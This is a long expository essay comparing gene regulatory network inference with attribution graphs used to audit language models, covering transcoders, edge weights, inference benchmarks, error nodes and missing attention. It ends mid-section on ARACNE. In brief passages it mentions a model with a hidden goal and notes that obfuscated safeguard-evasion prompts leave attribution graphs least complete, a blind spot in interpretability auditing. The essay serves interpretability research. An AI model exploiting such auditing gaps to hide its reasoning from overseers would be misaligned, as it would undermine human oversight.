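# Lessons from systems biology for reading causal graphs with thousands of nodes

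## What nodes and edges mean in gene networks and attribution graphs

Systems biology is the study of how genes, proteins and other molecules work together in large numbers. A central object in the field is the gene regulatory network, a directed graph in which an edge from one gene to another means that the first gene's product changes the second gene's activity. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain the steps by which a neural network turns an input into an output. One of its tools is the attribution graph, a directed graph that traces how a language model produced a particular output from a particular prompt.

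Gene networks and attribution graphs can both have thousands of nodes, too many for a person to take in by looking. Biologists have spent more than twenty years working out which edges in such graphs to believe and how to summarise them, and have published many of their own mistakes. Interpretability researchers now have a similar job. Whether the biologists' methods suit it depends on what the nodes and edges stand for.

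Auditors of AI systems want attribution graphs partly because a model's answer seldom shows how the model reached it. A model that correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas may have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled its capital, or it may have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and found evidence that it used both routes together. In their experience, attribution graphs can sometimes reveal worrying steps in a model's reasoning that do not appear in its responses, and one of their case studies concerned a model with a hidden goal. They also report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

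### Genes, transcription factors and regulatory edges

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA, a step called transcription. The cell then usually uses the RNA to make a protein. Some of these proteins, called transcription factors, bind to DNA near the start of particular genes and raise or lower the rate at which the cell transcribes them. Because transcription factors are products of genes, genes can regulate one another and so form a network.

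The standard small example is how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* handles lactose, the sugar in milk. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained the mechanism around 1960. It involves three neighbouring genes. According to the description of *PROKARYO*, a computer model of the system, *lacZ* codes for an enzyme that splits lactose into glucose and galactose, *lacY* for a protein that brings lactose into the cell, and *lacA* for another enzyme that plays no part in the regulation. When there is no lactose, a transcription factor called LacI binds to the DNA beside these genes and blocks their transcription. When lactose enters the cell, the cell converts some of it into a related sugar, allolactose, which binds to LacI and makes it detach from the DNA.

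That alone does not fully switch on the genes. A second transcription factor, CRP, has to bind nearby, which it does only in combination with cyclic AMP, a small molecule whose level drops when the cell has glucose, its preferred food. *Sensory Systems and Transcriptional Regulation in Escherichia coli* (Femerling, Gama-Castro and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a decision that combines two signals, in which the cell makes the lactose proteins when lactose is present and glucose is absent.

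As a graph, the system has five nodes and six edges. LacI has a negative edge to each of the three *lac* genes, and CRP has a positive edge to each. The graph omits lactose, glucose, allolactose and cyclic AMP, and it doesn't show that CRP has little effect while LacI is in place. Each edge also combines the rates of transcription, translation, binding and unbinding, most of which are unknown. *Complexity reduction by symmetry* (Álvarez-García, Liebermeister and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts of network structure therefore usually keep little more than the sign of each edge. *Network Analyses in Systems Biology* (Green, Şerban and colleagues) points out that such graphs also ignore where molecules are in the cell, which can matter a great deal, for example in a developing embryo.

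In *Flexible gold standards for transcription factor regulatory interactions in Escherichia coli K-12*, Lara, Gama-Castro and colleagues (2024) describe the rules of RegulonDB, a database of *E. coli* regulation that their group has curated for about thirty years. An edge from a transcription factor to a gene requires evidence that the factor binds near the start of the gene, and separate evidence that the gene's activity changes depending on whether the factor is present. A binding site alone is not enough, because the binding may have no effect.

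RegulonDB held 5,446 interactions by these rules in 2024, and Lara and colleagues rated 3,912 of them as reliable. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and Álvarez-García and colleagues count 1,843 of them in the regulatory network. Most of these must only be targets, since Femerling and colleagues put the number of transcription factors at about 300, with experimental evidence for 221. Human networks are larger. The collection in *Expanding the coverage of regulons from high-confidence prior knowledge* has 43,175 signed interactions for 1,186 transcription factors.

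These networks are large but sparse. *Gene network centrality analysis identifies key regulators coordinating day-night metabolic transitions* (2025) presents a network for a photosynthetic bacterium in which the 3,090 edges are about 0.09 percent of the possible ones, and the median gene has one regulator. The edges are also concentrated on a few nodes, which network analysts call hubs. The median transcription factor in that network has 14 targets, whereas CRP in *E. coli* regulates hundreds of genes, according to *Mutations in the Global Transcription Factor CRP/CAP*.

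### How biologists infer edges

Researchers can't read these edges from the genome. Experiments that show where a transcription factor binds are hard to extend to a whole network, so many groups instead measure gene activity and infer what regulation might have caused it.

In *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain*, Bajpe, Shin and colleagues (2026) assembled 584 RNA samples from one strain of *E. coli*, which their laboratory had grown on 45 carbon sources and under many other conditions. They discarded any sample whose repeat measurements had a correlation below 0.95. They then used independent component analysis, a statistical method that splits a large table of measurements into groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together. It produced 115 groups, and 77 of them overlapped significantly with the known targets of one or more regulators.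 Another 23 each had only one gene with a large weight, and Bajpe and colleagues think these probably capture noise. The membership of the groups also changed when the data included mutant strains.

Such measurements directly show only that certain genes vary together. Inferring that a particular regulator causes the variation is a further step, and the inference can be wrong. Green and colleagues note that network modellers use directed edges where they have causal information and undirected edges where they have only a correlation. Predicting individual edges from gene activity remains difficult even in *E. coli*, one of the best-understood organisms. The cyanobacterium study attributes this difficulty to indirect effects, factors that bind cooperatively, and timing.

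### From a language model to an attribution graph

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs one new token at a time. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier positions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, use artificial neurons to transform the information at a single position.

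A model's neurons make poor nodes for a graph, though they look like natural ones, because a single neuron can respond to several different things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection amounts to 25 that can't be considered separately.

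Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by training a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to supply better nodes. Its units are features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity and tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer. If the input exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to a reconstruction of the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real MLP outputs and penalises it for using many features at once. Lindsey and colleagues used this method for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on any one token, and its reconstruction error was about 22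 percent.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts, from which Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easy cases. So they build a *local* replacement model for each prompt they want to study, with two corrections. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as a constant at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream, fixing both at their values from the original model's run.

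After these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The main reason for freezing the attention patterns, though, is that information then passes from one feature to the next only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the features' own thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph can show which information moved between two tokens but not why the model moved it.

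The resulting attribution graph has four types of node:

- embedding nodes, which stand for the tokens of the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each feature active at a given token position, so that a feature active on two tokens appears twice
- error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder failed to reproduce and have no incoming edges
- output nodes, which stand for candidate next tokens

### The weight of an edge

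For an edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t*, Ameisen and colleagues define the weight as

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the virtual weight between the two features. The word "virtual" is there because no single number inside the model corresponds to it. It is the sum over every linear route from the output of *s* to the input of *t*, whether straight along the residual stream or by way of attention heads with their patterns frozen. It gives the amount by which the input to *t* rises for each unit of activation in *s*. One backward pass through the model, the same kind of calculation that training uses, yields all the incoming edges of a target at once.

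The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value that the feature compares with its threshold. Suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" has just three inputs, with these invented numbers:

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| an inhibiting feature | 2 | −0.35 | −0.7 |

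The pre-activation is 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 2.5. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active, and because these features pass on their pre-activation unchanged once it clears the threshold, its activation is also 2.5. The "Texas" edge accounts for 2.0 of this. Now take the "Texas" feature away. The pre-activation falls by exactly 2.0, to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls all the way to zero. The edge weight is therefore an exact share of the pre-activation, and only a guide to what would happen to the feature if the source disappeared. (The formula for this sum in *Circuit Tracing* prints the virtual weights alone, but the paper's own definition of an edge includes the source activation.)

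The edge also depends on the prompt. If another prompt activated "Texas" half as strongly and the virtual weight stayed the same, the edge would shrink to 1.0. The part of the virtual weight that runs through attention would usually change too, because attention patterns differ between prompts.

Real features have far more than three inputs. Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active features at around a hundred per token, and an unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 feature nodes. A feature can receive input only from earlier layers and from the same or earlier positions, but if the features are spread fairly evenly over the layers, there are still more than a million possible pairs. Most of these pairs are at least weakly connected, because all features draw on one shared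 residual stream. Pruning typically leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, whereas RegulonDB, after thirty years of curation, has about 5,400 edges for the whole of *E. coli*.

### How interpretability researchers came to borrow from biology

The research that led to attribution graphs has drawn on biology since at least 2020, when *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, compared interpretability to biology at the time microscopes first revealed cells. The paper proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that researchers should study circuits, which it defined as sets of features and the weights between them. For example, it traced how detectors for lines and simple curves in an image-recognition model combine into more elaborate curve detectors. It called its proposals speculative and printed them next to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made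 in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. The edges in these early circuits were the model's own weights, whereas later work accepted a stand-in model in order to get better nodes than neurons.

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) compared transcription networks, in which genes excite and inhibit one another, to neural networks, in which neurons do the same. Systems biologists had made good use of motifs, small wiring patterns that recur across a network, and Olah thought motifs could simplify neural networks too, in one case by a factor of as much as 50. But he warned that many of the classic methods for studying motifs assume very sparse graphs, and neural network weights are not sparse by default, so the methods do not carry over directly. He called the piece a rough note and advised readers to take the analogies with a large grain of salt. His warning about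 sparsity has held up well, since an unpruned attribution graph is far denser than a gene network in which the median gene has one regulator.

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. They compare attribution graphs to the wiring diagrams that neuroscientists make of the brain, and features to cells. They ask readers not to take the comparison with cells too literally because, unlike a cell, a feature is not yet clearly defined.

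### Inferred edges and computed edges

The main difference between gene networks and attribution graphs is that a biologist begins with nodes that hardly anyone disputes. The genes of *E. coli* have known positions on a sequenced genome, so two laboratories with quite different methods would start from nearly the same list. They would disagree about the edges, which both must infer from noisy measurements.

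The edges in an attribution graph, unlike most in gene networks, can be calculated directly. The researcher has every weight and activation of the model, without measurement noise, and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same prompt and transcoder should get the same edges. Establishing an edge weight therefore requires no repeat samples or significance tests. The uncertainty is in the choice of nodes and in whether a result about the replacement model also holds for the real one.

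There is no settled way to choose the nodes in an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. The features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. A researcher who trains a transcoder of a different size will therefore get different nodes and different edges, even though the edges are computed exactly.

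The graph also depends on the transcoder's design. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed all of them into features at the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the layer-by-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the real model works that way, the cross-layer graph has the mechanism wrong. Each graph exactly describes its own replacement model, so we cannot choose between them by checking the arithmetic.

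The two kinds of edge also differ in scope. An edge in RegulonDB is a claim about what a transcription factor can do, and it may rest on experiments in several growth conditions. An attribution edge applies to only one prompt, more like a record of the lactose system in one cell at one moment, with whatever sugars were present. The virtual weights along the residual stream are closer to a gene network because they stay the same across prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found them hard to use. Two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them, which has no effect on what the model does. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games. Ranking pairs higher if they were often active together made the list much more sensible, but the ranking then depended heavily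 on these co-activation statistics.

A mechanism found in the local replacement model may not be the one the original model uses. The two models' outputs match perfectly on the prompt the replacement was built for, but the corrections guarantee that match, so it is not evidence that they work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the step through Texas, but little evidence about the many other edges in the same graph that nobody has tested.

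## Establishing edges and finding what the graph leaves out

Biologists propose most regulatory edges from indirect evidence, using methods that range from simple correlation to experiments that disable one gene at a time. These methods have often scored modestly in large public tests. Researchers can compute the edges of an attribution graph exactly, so much of this inference is unnecessary there. But both kinds of graph leave out causes, and an exact edge weight does not help if an important step is missing.

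### Correlation and mutual information

The simplest way to propose edges is co-expression. The analyst measures how strongly the activity of every pair of genes correlates across many samples, then links the pairs with the strongest correlations. Correlation is symmetric, so it doesn't show which gene influences the other. Analysts often assign a direction by allowing only known transcription factors as sources.

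Correlation also works best for relationships that are close to a straight line. Suppose a gene is active only when its regulator is at a medium level, and that the regulator is low, medium and high equally often. The correlation between them is zero, although the regulator fully determines the gene. Mutual information can detect this. It is defined as

*I*(A; B) = *H*(A) + *H*(B) − *H*(A, B)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. In the example, the regulator has an entropy of 1.58 bits and the gene 0.92. The two together have 1.58, because anyone who knows the regulator's level already knows the gene's. The mutual information is therefore 0.92 bits. With real data, the analyst first has to sort the readings into bins such as low, medium and high.

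*Inferring Regulatory Networks from Expression Data Using Tree-Based Methods* (Huynh-Thu, Irrthum and colleagues, 2010) describes the simplest mutual-information network, which links two genes if their mutual information exceeds a fixed threshold. A refinement called CLR compares each pair's score with the other scores in the network, so that a gene that shares a little information with every other gene doesn't end up with hundreds of edges. Other refinements are designed to remove indirect edges.

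### GENIE3

Huynh-Thu and colleagues' own method, GENIE3, treats finding edges as a prediction problem. If the activity of some genes helps to predict the activity of another, they may be its regulators. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Rescale the readings so that every gene has a variance of 1.
2. Choose a target gene and treat the other genes, or only the known transcription factors, as its candidate regulators.
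3. Grow 1,000 decision trees that predict the target, each from a random resample of the data. At each branch, draw some candidates at random, then pick the one candidate and cut-off that best separate samples with high target activity from samples with low activity.
4. Credit the chosen candidate with the variance that the split removes. Add up its credit within each tree and average over the trees.
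5. Repeat for every gene, and merge all the scores into one ranked list of edges.

The credit for splitting a set of samples *S* into *S*₁ and *S*₂ is

*n*·Var(*S*) − *n*₁·Var(*S*₁) − *n*₂·Var(*S*₂)

where *n*, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of samples. Suppose that a target has readings of −1, −1, 1 and 1 in four samples, which gives *n*·Var(*S*) = 4. If regulator A is low in the first two samples and high in the others, splitting on A leaves two groups with no variance, and A gets a credit of 4. If regulator B is low in the first and third samples, each group still contains a −1 and a 1, and B gets nothing.

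GENIE3 makes few assumptions about how regulators combine, and it assigns each edge a direction, since predicting B from A is a different task from predicting A from B. But a target can also be a good predictor of its regulator, so the direction is only a guess. Huynh-Thu and colleagues also leave open where to cut the ranked list, and that cutoff determines how many edges the network has.

### Binding evidence and interventions

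Chromatin immunoprecipitation, or ChIP, provides another kind of evidence by showing where a transcription factor is located on the DNA. Researchers fix proteins to the DNA they are touching, use an antibody to pull out one transcription factor, and identify the DNA fragments that come with it. Correlations can't provide this location, but it is only half of the evidence RegulonDB requires for an edge.

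Interventions give the most direct evidence of causation. *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* (Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a chain of three proteins, in which RAF activates MEK and MEK activates ERK. An observed correlation between RAF and MEK activity is consistent with causation in either direction. If ERK activity falls after a researcher disables RAF, then RAF affects ERK. The experiment doesn't show that the effect is direct, and in this case it runs through MEK. Perturb-seq, which disables many genes in turn and measures the response in single cells, has made data from such experiments available for thousands of genes.

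### How a hidden common cause creates a false edge

Suppose that an unmeasured factor H drives two genes:

A = H + noise

B = H + separate noise

If H and both noises have a variance of 1, then A and B each have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1. Their correlation is 0.5, though neither affects the other. Co-expression, mutual information and GENIE3 would all tend to propose an edge between them. Collecting more samples would only make the estimate of that correlation more precise. Measuring H would reveal the mistake, because the association disappears among samples with the same value of H. An experiment that raises A would also reveal it, because B would not respond.

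The lactose genes *lacZ* and *lacY* rise and fall together because LacI and CRP control both, so an algorithm given only those two genes would connect them. Allowing only transcription factors as sources removes that edge, but not a false edge between two transcription factors that share an unmeasured regulator.

The arithmetic of an attribution graph can't produce this error, because the graph's edges are not correlations. If two features both respond to something the transcoder failed to capture, each gets an edge from an error node, but this doesn't create an edge between them. Gene networks usually have no such placeholder for a hidden cause. The problem can return when researchers use co-activation statistics to decide which virtual weights to look at, since two features may be active together only because something else activates both.

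### The DREAM5 challenge

Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, warn that papers introducing an inference method naturally focus on its advantages and can give too optimistic a picture. They compared 35 methods in DREAM5, the fifth in a series of yearly systems biology contests. Participating teams submitted 29 of the methods, and the organisers ran the other six, which were standard tools.

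The teams received gene activity data from *E. coli*, baker's yeast, the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and a simulated network. The *E. coli* data covered 4,297 genes in 805 samples. The organisers had replaced the gene names with codes and did not reveal the organisms, so nobody could look up known edges or adjust a method until it found them. The developers of *TIGRESS*, one of the entries, recall that they had only the measurements and a list of transcription factors. They learned after the deadline that one of the networks was simulated.

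Each team submitted a ranked list of up to 100,000 edges per network. For *E. coli*, the organisers scored the lists against a reference network of 2,066 well-supported interactions from RegulonDB. They measured precision (the share of predicted edges that are in the reference network) and recall (the share of the reference network that the prediction finds). Recall rises and precision usually falls as more of the ranked list is included. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to zero for a random one when true edges are rare.

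No method was best on every network. Of the teams' methods, GENIE3 and one based on analysis of variance had the best overall scores, but they came first only on *E. coli*. Methods of the same type often performed very differently. Regression methods ranged from third best to fourth worst, and the better ones all resampled the data. Yeast was much harder than *E. coli*, and better algorithms would not have fixed this. Inference from gene activity assumes that the RNA levels of a transcription factor and its targets tend to rise and fall together, and Marbach and colleagues found that this held in *E. coli* but not in yeast.

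They then built a consensus network by averaging the ranks each edge received from the different teams. It came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, and had by far the best overall score. Combining even five randomly chosen methods usually worked better than using one alone. The benefit was larger when the methods were of different types, because methods of the same type tended to propose the same edges and so share mistakes. Including a few poor methods did little harm to the consensus.

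For *E. coli*, the organisers kept the top 1,688 consensus edges, at an estimated precision of 50 percent. They ran laboratory tests on 53 edges that involved five transcription factors and were not in RegulonDB. For each factor, they grew normal bacteria and a strain without the factor, both with and without a chemical that activates it. A real target should respond to the chemical in the normal bacteria, but weakly or not at all in the strain without the factor. The tests supported 23 of the 53 edges, or 43 percent.

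The success rate varied a lot between transcription factors. Ten of twelve predictions held up for PurR, which regulates production of some of the building blocks of DNA. None did for RhaR, which controls the breakdown of a sugar called rhamnose. No sample in the data had tested growth on rhamnose, so the algorithms had no data on RhaR in action. That can be only part of the explanation, since no sample had tested the response to copper either, and four of seven predictions for the copper regulator CueR were right.

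The follow-up also shows a weakness in the scoring. A reference network is incomplete, so an edge missing from it may be a discovery. RegulonDB alone could not have confirmed any of the 23.

### Benchmarks on single cells

Each DREAM5 sample averaged gene activity over many cells. Biologists can now measure gene activity in individual cells, which gives far more data points but also more gaps, because the measurement often records a zero for genes that are only slightly active. This error is called dropout.

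BEELINE, a 2020 benchmark, tested 12 algorithms on more than 400 simulated datasets and five real ones. The three algorithms that did best on simple synthetic networks were close to random on simulations of four published models of development. On real data, the organisers compared the top predictions with binding measured in the same type of cell. Most algorithms did about as well as random guessing, and none did more than 1.5 times as well. Many of the false edges were indirect. Combining algorithms did not reliably beat the best single one, which suggests that the DREAM5 consensus result is less general than it first seemed.

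Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues argued in *CausalBench* (2022; journal version 2025) that tests on synthetic data do not reflect performance in real systems, and built a benchmark from real interventions. According to the review *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration*, the benchmark has more than 200,000 interventional data points from two cell lines, and methods that used the interventions did not significantly outperform methods that ignored them. Interventional data should in principle make inference easier, and this result reflected the limits of the methods of the time more than the limits of interventions. In *The CausalBench Challenge* (2025), Chevalley and colleagues report that the winners of a later open contest improved significantly on the earlier methods.

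*geneRNIB*, another benchmark from 2025, addresses two problems, that there is no universally accepted ground truth and that regulation depends on context. It uses eight metrics on five datasets. It stays open to new methods, datasets and metrics, and its organisers rescore all the earlier networks whenever they add one. Here too, simple correlation-based models often did better than more complex ones.

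Oddly, correlation does about as well as methods designed to find causes. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, point out that real data have many problems at once, so a benchmark on them can show that a method failed but not why. They simulated networks of 25 genes in 800 cells and introduced seven problems separately, at five levels of severity. They tested six methods, three of which try to recover causal structure. PC discards links that other genes can explain, GES searches for the graph that fits best without being too complex, and NOTEARS fits linear equations to all the genes together while ruling out loops. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, ignoring the direction of links.

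| Method | Clean data | Change at 80% dropout | Change with 16 hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.81 | −0.28 | −0.21 |
| Mutual information | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| GENIE3 | 0.90 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| PC | 0.92 | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| GES | 0.94 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| NOTEARS | 0.99 | −0.46 | −0.34 |

The causal methods clearly outperform the others on clean data. At 80 percent dropout, they do no better than plain correlation, and the scores of GENIE3 and mutual information drop sharply. When there are hidden common causes, all six methods score within a narrow range, from 0.59 to 0.70. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues regard this as a theoretical limit and recommend interventional data wherever hidden causes are likely.

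They also sorted the errors by type, a breakdown that a single score does not show. With strong feedback between genes, about 70 percent of the edges that NOTEARS predicted were right and 3 percent were backwards. For correlation, 23 percent were right and 23 percent were backwards, as expected from a method that does not identify direction.

The simulation favours the causal methods because it generates data from the kind of linear equations that NOTEARS and GES assume, although a nonlinear version gave similar patterns. It also includes only 25 genes, far fewer than a genome contains. I trust the exact ranking of the methods less than the explanation of why they fail.

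### How the reference network changes the winner

In *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured how often changing one part of a test reverses the ranking of two methods. He compared each pair among six methods, including GENIE3 and random baselines, using existing results on human kidney, lung and immune cells.

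| What changed | Reversals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 34 of 106 | 32.1% | 24.0–41.5% |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% | 13.5–26.7% |
| Candidate edges | 22 of 135 | 16.3% | 11.0–23.4% |
| Handling of gene names | 0 of 165 | 0% | 0–2.3% |

Nearly a third of the comparisons between methods reverse when the reference network changes. If the rankings were random, about half would reverse, so the rankings carry some information, but results from one reference network are weak evidence that a method is best. The reference networks draw on different kinds of evidence, such as curated interactions between transcription factors and genes, or text-mined associations. A method may be better at predicting one kind than another, in which case both rankings are correct but measure different things.

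The candidate edges are the pairs of genes that the test allows as possible answers. Restricting them to pairs with a known regulator and a known target raises the share of true edges. Kendiukhov shows that a change in this share can't reorder the rankings by itself, because it changes the size of the gap between two methods but not its sign. In every reversal, the methods' relative ability to tell true from false edges had changed.

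The 32.1 percent figure comes from immune cells only, and two methods that both perform near random will easily swap ranks. Kendiukhov recommends reporting results for at least two reference networks and two sets of candidate edges, which takes little extra work because it doesn't require rerunning the inference.

### What gene activity data miss

No algorithm can recover a cause that left no trace in the data. Most of the methods above use RNA levels, but a transcription factor's effect depends on the state of the protein. Lactose, for example, switches on the *lac* genes through LacI protein already in the cell, so the amount of *lacI* RNA need not change. An algorithm may therefore find no relation between *lacI* and *lacZ* readings, although the edge between them is one of the best established in biology.

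More complex cells have more of this hidden regulation, which Marbach and colleagues think is the likely reason for the poor results on yeast. Cells commonly change a protein's behaviour by attaching a phosphate group to it, but according to Lobentanzer and colleagues, the function of more than 95 percent of the known cases in human cells is unknown. Biologists can also measure proteins and DNA binding, but this requires further experiments, which have gaps too.

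### Missing attention

The most serious omission from an attribution graph is often why an attention head attended to a particular token, because the method freezes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies where this omission mattered little, but they report that it made their graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts.

In one simple test of copying from context, the prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Researchers already understood how small models do this. A type of attention head called an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word after it. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the token "Sally" lead to features for saying "Sally", which lead to the output. Every edge is correct, but the graph omits the match between the two occurrences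 of "Aunt", which is what explains the copying.

In another case, the model had to choose the year in which World War II ended from three options, and correctly answered B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these played a crucial role. They suggest that the model attends to the option with this mark, but say that this account involves significant conjecture.

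Such an omission can also make a node look unimportant. When the model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns.

Researchers can trace the structure of attention. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most where their dot product is largest. Both vectors are linear in the residual stream once the scaling factors are fixed. If the residual stream is a sum of features, the dot product is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In the Aunt Sally case, the pair "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt" should make a large contribution. The number of pairs makes this analysis difficult. With 235 active features on each of two tokens, a single head has up to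 55,225 pairs, and several heads may be involved.

Kamath and colleagues took this approach later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They attribute attention scores to pairs of features and work out which heads carry the edges of a graph. This provides the kind of explanation that the induction and multiple-choice graphs lacked. But the method relies on learned features, so its account of attention also omits anything those features fail to capture.

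### Suppressed features

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they miss features that matter because something has switched them off. Ameisen and colleagues describe how, in Haiku, features for familiar people and questions suppress a set of "can't answer" features. When the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, part of the explanation may be that the "can't answer" features were wrongly inactive, and the graph doesn't show them.

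Inactive nodes are easier to find in gene networks. In a cell without lactose, LacI keeps *lacZ* almost silent, but *lacZ* is still on the list of genes, and a researcher who deletes *lacI* will see it become active. A list of every inactive feature in a transcoder would be too long to be useful in the same way. So Ameisen and colleagues compare pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and include any feature that is active on at least one of them. This resembles growing bacteria with and without lactose, and it works when the researcher already has some idea of what to vary. Ameisen and colleagues also propose looking for features that would become active after the removal of one other feature, which would not require guessing what to vary.

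### Error nodes

Nobody can interpret an error node, and a path traced back to one stops there because it has no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure this effect on a graph with two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from something other than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only paths that run all the way from the prompt to the output. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A version with a separate transcoder for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

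On some prompts, error nodes hide part of the causal path. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see the features involved in the refusal but could not trace what had activated them. They were not surprised, because the prompt was very unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on.

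I think this is a worse problem for auditors than an average score suggests. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text, so the graph is likely to be least complete on some of the prompts auditors most want to understand. The rhamnose predictions in DREAM5 may have failed for a similar reason, since the data did not include the relevant condition. An attribution graph at least has error nodes that make the gap visible, so there is little excuse for publishing one without reporting how much of its influence comes from them.

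### Which practices carry over

Scoring against several references is worth adapting to interpretability. The field has no equivalent of RegulonDB, and one would be hard to build because each transcoder has its own features. But researchers can still compare two methods for making graphs on several tests, such as how well each predicts the effect of suppressing features and how much of the output each explains, using more than one set of prompts. If the better method changes with the test, they should report that, as Kendiukhov recommends for gene networks.

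Blind contests should carry over well too. In DREAM5, teams made predictions without knowing the answers, and someone else scored them. This was the contest's main benefit, and it doesn't depend on biology. Interpretability researchers usually choose their own prompts, label their own features and judge whether the resulting explanation makes sense. In a contest, the organisers could supply a model and some prompts, and keep the results of some interventions secret. Teams with different transcoders would have no common list of nodes, so they would have to predict changes in the model's output, and could not simply average their edges into a consensus network as Marbach and colleagues did.

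The third practice is to test methods on systems whose wiring is already known. Biologists have to simulate such systems, whereas AI researchers can build real ones. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The biologists' experience suggests using these models mainly to find faults in methods. The best algorithms on BEELINE's synthetic networks did badly on more realistic ones, and NOTEARS scored 0.99 on clean simulated data but lost its advantage with dropout. A method that recovers a compiled circuit may still fail on a large trained model, where features overlap and the transcoder makes errors, but failure on a known circuit shows a definite problem. In the Aunt Sally prompt, for example, researchers could see at once that the graph was missing the induction mechanism because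 they already knew how induction heads worked.

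## Pruning weak and indirect edges

Scoring every pair of genes produces far more edges than a cell has regulatory links. Biologists use a simple cutoff to remove edges that are too weak to trust. They also remove strong edges that are indirect, such as a link between A and C that exists only because A affects B and B affects C. The edges in an attribution graph are already direct effects, so researchers prune it only to make it small enough to read. But the calculation they use to decide what to keep is the reverse of one that biologists use to remove indirect edges.

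### ARACNE's triangle rule

ARACNE, an algorithm from Andrea Califano's group, finds indirect edges by looking at triangles. It relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. If A and C interact only through B, then

*I*(A; C) ≤ min( *I*(A; B), *I*(B; C) )

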